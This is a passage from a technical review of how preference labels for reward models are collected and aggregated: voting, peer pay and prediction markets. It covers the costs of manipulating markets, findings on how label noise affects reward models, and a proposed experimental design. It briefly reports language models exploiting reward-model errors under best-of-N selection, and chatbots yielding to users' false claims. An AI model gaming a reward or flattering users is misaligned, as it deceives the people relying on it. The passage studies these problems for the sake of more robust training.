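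Slow verdicts reduce accuracy, because traders don't want to tie up money for a small gain. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets and found that prices were biased towards 50% when the outcome was far in the future. In Maresca's simulation with language models as traders, extending the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, and paying interest on bets restored most of the lost accuracy. A developer whose panel reports within a few weeks can probably ignore the problem.

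### Random bets in live markets

People who argue that markets can withstand manipulation usually cite a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. According to the summary in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders expected manipulators to place biased orders and discounted them, so prices remained accurate. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can improve a market, because someone who trades at bad prices gives informed people more reason to take part. Both arguments assume that informed people are watching the market. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory studies typically use a few markets and ask students about abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn.

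Colin Camerer reported a similarly reassuring field experiment in 1998. He placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold. They selected 817 markets on questions such as election results and the progress of AI, then randomly raised each price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. They made each change with a single bet and did not defend the new price. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone only 44% of the change in two months.

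The busier markets recovered faster.

| Feature of the market | Change undone in a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% |
| More total trading than the median | 31% | 19% |
| Recent trading (past 24 hours) above the median | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all four differences are in the direction the researchers' model predicts. In the model, traders who partly believe the market price correct a false price less fully, and an independent estimate such as Metaculus's gives them another source to rely on. Preference labelling usually has no such estimate. It also has fewer traders. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market with fewer than ten, and most pairs of answers would fall below that.

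The researchers spent at most 200 units of play money, worth \$2 in charitable donations, to move each market's price, and they skipped markets that would have cost more. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency could be redeemed for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points for an average of \$15.72. Prices again recovered only partly in the six days with complete data. These sums are what the researchers bet, and their expected loss was smaller because the shares might still pay out.

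If the prices were training labels, pushing a price from 60 to 65 cents would raise the reward gap on that pair from 0.41 to 0.62. After the price recovered by the average amount over 60 days, the gap would still be about 0.52. Random errors of this size would partly cancel out across a dataset, but a manipulator would push every relevant pair in the same direction.

### One rich trader among a hundred

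*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election betting market with 100 ordinary bettors and one rich bettor who always valued the contract 10 cents too highly. In each of 100 rounds, the ordinary bettors received new information about the election, updated their beliefs and traded. The price became noticeably wrong only when the rich bettor had about 40% of all the money.

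Smart and colleagues also derived a simple formula for where the price settles:

$$\text{price error} = \text{share of the money} \times \text{error in the rich bettor's valuation}$$

If traders with 40% of the money value a contract 10 cents too high, its price will be 4 cents too high. The formula has no threshold, so the 40% figure probably marks the point at which the error stands out from the simulation's noise. That figure shouldn't reassure anyone who runs a market with five annotators. Suppose four of them think answer A has a 40% chance of beating B, while the fifth has a fifth of the money and trades as though A were certain to win. The fifth annotator's valuation is 60 cents too high, which raises the price by 12 cents, to 52, and makes A the favourite.

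The simulation makes it easy for the price to recover from a shock by assuming that every ordinary bettor gets a new, independent and unbiased signal in each round, so some bettors always have a reason to correct the price. An annotator reads two answers once and gets no new signal later. The simulation also varies how much bettors copy the market price. Moderate copying made little difference to how quickly the price recovered, but when bettors relied on the price alone, recovery slowed and the price began to oscillate.

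### Moving the verdict instead of the price

A trader who has already bet may find it easier to influence the result. Dai and colleagues found apparent cases of this on Polymarket, a large betting site, in a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on the main Bitcoin exchange jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each deadline, and the price partly reversed soon afterwards. In the tenth of periods with the most unusual late orders, when those orders went against a side that had looked at least 90% certain to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

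They identified 821 accounts that made \$8.2 million in the flagged periods and roughly broke even in the rest. They selected these accounts by their profits and didn't observe anyone's intentions, but a later rule change supports their explanation. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on the average Bitcoin price over the final minute, and the suspicious pattern largely disappeared. Dahan and colleagues had made a similar change in their last three product markets by valuing shares at the average price over the whole session. They recommend this partly to discourage gaming in the closing minutes.

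Averaging over judges has the same effect in a preference market. Suppose a population is evenly split between A and B, and a trader who holds 84.7 A contracts can bribe one judge. If that judge decides alone, the bribe is worth \$42. If the majority of 25 judges decides, the bribe raises A's chance from 50% to 58% and is worth \$6.83. If each contract pays the share of the 25 judges who chose A, the bribe raises the average payment by 2 cents per contract, or \$1.69 in total.

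### The price of a wrong label

Under the LMSR, the cost of holding a false price depends on the liquidity $b$ and on how many people correct it. If A's true chance is $p$ and a manipulator moves the price from $p$ to $q$, the manipulator's average loss is

$$b\left[p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The next table uses the running example, in which 40% of people prefer A to B, and sets $b$ to \$10.30, the level at which the market would pay a fifth annotator for reading the answers. A price of 40 cents, which matches the share of people who prefer A, gives A a score 0.41 lower than B's.

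| False price for A | Loss if the judges prefer B | Average loss | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | \$4.18 | \$0.84 | 0.41 |
| 70 cents | \$7.14 | \$1.98 | 0.85 |
| 80 cents | \$11.32 | \$3.93 | 1.39 |
| 90 cents | \$18.46 | \$7.73 | 2.20 |

Reversing the label costs 84 cents on average if nobody trades afterwards. Anyone who knows the honest price can push the price back to 40 cents and expect to gain those 84 cents. The manipulator then has to pay again to reverse the label. Holding the price at 60 cents costs \$4.18 on average against four corrections and about \$836 against a thousand. With five annotators per pair, a manipulator who trades last faces no corrections.

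The annotators may not recognise the false price either. If their impressions match the eventual verdict 70% of the time, an honest annotator who prefers A would move the price from 40 cents to 61, so a manipulator who moves it to 60 looks just like an honest annotator. Suppose the next annotator prefers B and trusts the price. That annotator lowers it to 39 cents, but would have lowered it to 22 without the manipulation. The honest trade hides the manipulation by returning the price to about where it started, but leaves it 17 cents too high.

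Splitting a budget across thousands of markets makes each one cheap to move. With $b$ at \$10.30, the developer could lose at most \$7.14 on a pair, or about \$71,000 on 10,000 pairs. If the same \$71,000 backed a single market, $b$ could be \$103,000, and moving the price from 40 to 60 cents would cost \$8,350 on average. A trader who corrected the price could expect to gain the same amount, which is enough to interest a professional. Reversing all 10,000 small markets would also cost a manipulator about \$8,350, but most manipulators care about far fewer pairs. Reversing 300 comparisons that involve one brand would cost about \$250, close to the \$280 it would cost under the agreement payment.

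Finding those 300 pairs is also expensive for everyone else. At 47 cents of reading time per pair, someone checking at random would spend nearly \$16 for each manipulated price they found, and would gain 84 cents by correcting it. They could recover some of that by improving unmanipulated prices along the way, but with $b$ at this level, there is little left to earn once five people have traded. Traders in an election market don't have to search for the manipulated price, because they all watch the same one.

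If the developer settles only 5% of the bets and raises $b$ to compensate, the manipulator's average loss stays the same, but the stake needed to reverse each label rises from \$4.18 to about \$84, or about \$25,000 for 300 pairs. Limiting how much each person can bet would then offer some protection if the manipulator can't open several accounts. Abernethy and Frongillo's market, in which people bet on changes to the model, would also let one informed trader correct hundreds of labels at once.

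### Market making among language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) uses market terms to describe a conversation between two copies of a language model. The first copy, called the market maker, gives its probability that a claim is true. The second, called the trader, writes an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible. The market maker then gives a new probability, and the two continue until its last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other or it has given ten.

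On questions about facts, common sense and ethics, most models' final answers were more accurate than their first ones. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. The GPT and Llama models usually gained less, and both families lost about one point on questions about justice. For OpenAI's two open-weight models, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones on four of the five datasets.

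Neither copy had any money to lose, and the trader's instructions rewarded it for changing the probability whether or not the change was right. The experiment also compared a long exchange with a single answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Gho and colleagues didn't test a deliberately deceptive trader, and every question had a right answer. The results may help someone who wants models to check each other's facts, but they are weak evidence of how human annotators would trade on a question of taste.

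## Testing the methods against each other on one pool of annotators

No published study appears to have compared voting rules, peer payments and betting markets on the same preference data and then trained a reward model on each result. Hosseini and colleagues came closest in *SP-Rank*, which compared three voting rules with and without people's predictions of each other's votes, but included no market and no payment that depended on other participants' answers. Chen and colleagues compared several peer payments, but only on simulated rankings and existing data about sushi. Hossain and colleagues discuss public voting, peer prediction and markets together, but their analysis is theoretical. The studies also differ in their participants, questions and measures of success, so comparing their results can't show which method is best.

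A team with its own annotators could run the missing comparison. The design should depend on how strongly label quality affects the finished model, because a method may produce better labels without changing the model much.

### How label errors affect the finished model

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the labels in an Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test data by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one.

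The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer in a pair, and a share $s$ of labels are wrong at random. The first answer's expected share of the votes is then

$$s + (1-2s)\,p$$

With $s$ at 10%, a 70–30 split becomes 66–34 and the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66, but the first answer still scores higher. Small gaps are multiplied by about $1-2s$, so a wrong-label rate of 25%, which is between Wu's two figures, would halve them. Random carelessness therefore mostly weakens the training signal, and developers can partly make up for it by training harder. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as a shared habit of choosing the longer one, can change which answer scores higher.

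Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the narrowest score gaps did far more damage than reversing those with the widest. The formula implies the opposite, since reversing a 52–48 pair changes its expected vote share by 4 points and reversing a 90–10 pair changes it by 80. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on this result.

Errors may matter more in small datasets. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on fewer than 9,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random points on a seven-point scale, which reverses about 11% of preferences, lowered the score on a standard benchmark from 0.843 to 0.804. That is about four times the loss Wu found, but it comes from one training run per condition. In the same experiment, shifting 75% of labels by one point gave 0.808 but shifting all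 of them gave 0.846, so chance differences between runs may be as large as this loss.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, and a similar method lost performance quickly as the share of reversed labels rose. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels that a model flagged as wrong, 25% of one dataset and 20% of another, and a language model trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals. So correcting labels can help, although a model's disagreement with a label doesn't prove the label wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and some of those labels may reflect differences of taste.

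A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model either. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for this, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar difference in practice. Its scores tracked best-of-N results, but top-scoring reward models often failed to help in reinforcement learning when they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained.

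### A proposed comparison

The following design is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. The team recruits one pool of annotators and randomly assigns them to four groups. All groups work from the same list of prompts, each with the same three answers. Two answers wouldn't be enough, because Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries would then agree. Five people in each group judge every pair of answers. The team uses the first group's judgements in two arms, which differ only in how the votes are processed.

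| Arm | What annotators do | Labels for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | Judge pairs for flat pay | All five judgements |
| Majority labels | The same judgements as above | The majority's choice |
| Peer pay | Judge pairs for pay that depends on matching colleagues | All five judgements |
| Added predictions | Judge pairs and predict the split, for flat pay | The surprisingly popular answer |
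| Small market | Trade in turn on a later verdict | The closing price |

The peer-pay arm uses ordinary fitting so that any difference from the first arm comes from the payment. The team should also fit a reward model to only the votes of the group that makes predictions, in case the prediction question changes how people vote. Every reward model should start from the same base model as the language model it will be used with.

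Liu and colleagues point out that developers can't grade an individual annotator by the finished model's performance, because the model is trained on many people's work. Keeping each arm's data separate lets the team grade each method by the performance of the model trained on its data, but it still can't grade individual annotators this way.

Half of the prompts should have known answers and half should be matters of taste. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend check questions whose answers are certain and which look like all the other questions. As candidates, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In their experiment with 90 annotators, these questions were better than instructions such as "Please select the first option" at separating good work from bad.

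Such questions catch inattentive people but are too easy for comparing aggregation rules, because every rule should get nearly all of them right. The team also needs questions that many annotators get wrong, with answers that experts have checked. In some of these, the longer answer should be wrong, since a reward model's confidence may reflect a preference for length.

In the market, known answers settle the bets on questions of fact, and one new judge's choice settles each bet on a question of taste. Traders shouldn't learn how any bet was settled until the experiment ends.

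### Measures for each kind of question

| Measure | Questions with a known answer | Questions of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with known answers or an expert panel | Main measure | Unsuitable, unless the experts' taste is the target |
| Agreement with held-out judgements | Can reward a shared mistake | Main measure |
| Calibration | Answers with a predicted 80% chance should be right 80% of the time | Predicted vote shares should match fresh votes |
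| Quality of best-of-16 answers | Experts look for errors | Fresh judges choose between two arms' selections |
| Cost per usable judgement | Suitable | Suitable |
| Shift caused by a hired minority | How many more wrong answers win | How far predicted vote shares move |

The held-out judges should be people who labelled nothing in the experiment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who labelled its training data, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the labelling process. The market has an advantage on questions of taste because its traders earn money by predicting what fresh judges will prefer. This advantage is fair if those judges represent the product's users.

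Majority labels will probably lead to poor calibration because they push scores far apart. The team can correct much of this, without changing the order of the scores, by dividing every score in an arm by one constant chosen on separate data. It should report calibration before and after the correction.

For the best-of-16 test, a language model writes 16 answers to each new prompt and every reward model scores them. Judges then compare the top-scoring answer from each arm's model with the one from the model trained on ordinary labels. Detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 780 prompts on which the two answers differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that generating more answers per prompt makes it easier to find ones that exploit a reward model's errors, so the team should repeat part of the test with 64 answers.

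Cost per usable judgement is the total spent on an arm, including bonuses, verdicts and rejected work, divided by the number of judgements that pass quality checks. Every arm has to use the same checks, or the arm with the laxest checks will look cheapest.

To measure manipulation, the team hires extra participants as attackers, gives them an aim such as raising the scores of answers that use bullet points, and pays them according to how far the scores move. The attackers in each arm get the same budget. The team can add attackers' judgements to the voting arms afterwards, but attackers in the market have to trade live because other traders respond to the price. None of the reward models from this part should go into a product.

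### Sample size and budget

Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time in one arm and 73% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test at the 5% level, the team needs this many independent judgements per arm:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.73\times0.27)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}550$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

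Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more accurate than others. If each person gives $m$ judgements, the standard correction multiplies the sample by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between people. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to users' false claims, applies the same formula to 480 items based on only ten medical questions. If annotators' true accuracies mostly lie between 57% and 83%, $\rho$ is about 0.02.

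| Judgements per person | Judgements needed per arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,550 | 3,550 |
| 20 | 4,900 | 245 |
| 100 | 10,600 | 106 |
| 500 | 39,000 | 78 |

With fewer than 71 people per arm, no number of judgements would be enough.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how much this can matter in real data. They simulated comparisons between two models, using a dataset in which the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. They needed 500 ratings to tell the models apart by accuracy when they ignored the batches, and 2,500 when they accounted for them. They tried only certain sample sizes, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

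At 100 judgements per person, 710 prompts with known answers would supply 10,650 judgements per group. Adding 710 prompts on matters of taste brings the total to 21,300 judgements from 213 people. Judgements of the same pair are also related, because some pairs are harder than others. Using the same prompts in every group removes much of this problem, and the team can estimate the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both people and prompts. It should also name one main comparison in advance. If it tests four arms against ordinary labels and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the number of judgements needed rises from 3,550 to about 5,040, before the correction for repeated judgements.

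At \$15 an hour, the rate in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a three-minute comparison costs 75 cents. Each group costs about \$16,000, and all four cost about \$64,000, not including pay for experts, held-out judges and attackers.

The same budget covers a different number of prompts under each method. If predicting the split takes 30 seconds, the budget covers about 1,220 prompts instead of 1,420. In the market, five traders would earn about \$4.80 per pair if we scale the earlier estimate to \$15 an hour. With another \$1 per pair for the verdicts that a real project would have to buy, the budget covers about 920 prompts, which makes the market's results less precise. The team should compare the arms twice, once on all the data each budget bought, to see which method is the better value, and once on only the prompts that all arms completed, to see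 which produces better labels.

Peer pay can match the flat wage if the team totals it over 100 comparisons. Suppose it adds \$1.58 when an annotator matches a randomly chosen colleague and subtracts \$1.50 when they differ. Someone who matches 73% of the time earns about \$75, the same as under flat pay, and someone who guesses averages about \$4. A guaranteed minimum wage would be fairer to careful people with unusual tastes but would weaken the incentive. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also kept overall pay equal, in an experiment on people working with AI advice, while moving the bonus to cases where the AI was unsure.

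Testing the reward models takes fewer people, because every model can score the same held-out pairs. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the labels changed the reward model's preference on 11% of test pairs. If the models from two arms disagree that often, about 1,000 independent held-out judgements would be enough to detect a 3-point difference in accuracy. Detecting Wu's 0.9-point difference would take about 11,000.

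The smaller difference may be more realistic. Raising annotators' accuracy from 70% to 73% is equivalent to correcting random reversals in about 6.5% of labels, so it might raise the reward model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The experiment could therefore show that a method improves labels without showing that it improves the reward model. Training each reward model several times from different random starting points, as Wu did, would help separate small effects from chance.

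A small pilot can test the software and payments but can't show which method works best. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared how often human annotators agreed on items with helpful images and on items with misleading ones. With 50 items of each kind, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so an observed change of 8 points was inconclusive.

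### Signs of failure in each arm

| Arm | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | Scores follow answer length more closely than fresh judges' choices do |
| Majority labels | Many winners change when the team drops one annotator per pair at random |
| Peer pay | Agreement rises while accuracy on known answers falls |
| Added predictions | Most predictions sit near 50%, or a few extreme ones decide the winner |
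| Small market | Closing prices track one trader, or whoever trades last |

Some reliance on length is normal. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, so a higher correlation can also indicate careless labelling.

If annotators under peer pay agree more often than the flat-pay group but are less accurate, they may be using a shortcut such as answer length, or asking the same chatbot. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that as AI help approaches perfect accuracy, payments based on accuracy or agreement have to grow without limit to keep people doing the work themselves, because their own effort then rarely changes what they earn. Warning signs would include several people making the same unusual mistake and judgements arriving faster than anyone could read the answers.

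Shared chatbots would also undermine the market, which relies on traders making different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of AI traders that had gone through the same kind of preference training. By the same formula as for repeated judgements, ten such traders are worth

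$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.70}\approx 1.4$$

independent ones. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single model working alone.

The team can check whether one person dominates the human market by recalculating the closing prices without each trader's bets in turn. The results are approximate because the other traders responded to the bets being removed. If removing one person changes the favourite on far more pairs than removing anyone else does, the prices mostly reflect that person's opinion. The team can then use the known answers to check whether that person is an expert or just a heavy bettor.

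In every arm, the reward model's own scores are a poor guide to whether selection is working. Wu had reward models choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reversing half the labels made them equivalent to coin flips, so the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu judged quality with another reward model, whereas the proposed test uses people.

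Annotators may not notice if the software records the wrong choice. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and then explain some of their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. The participants did not object in 91% of 200 such cases. Before the experiment starts, staff should therefore enter test judgements in every arm and compare them with what the database stored.
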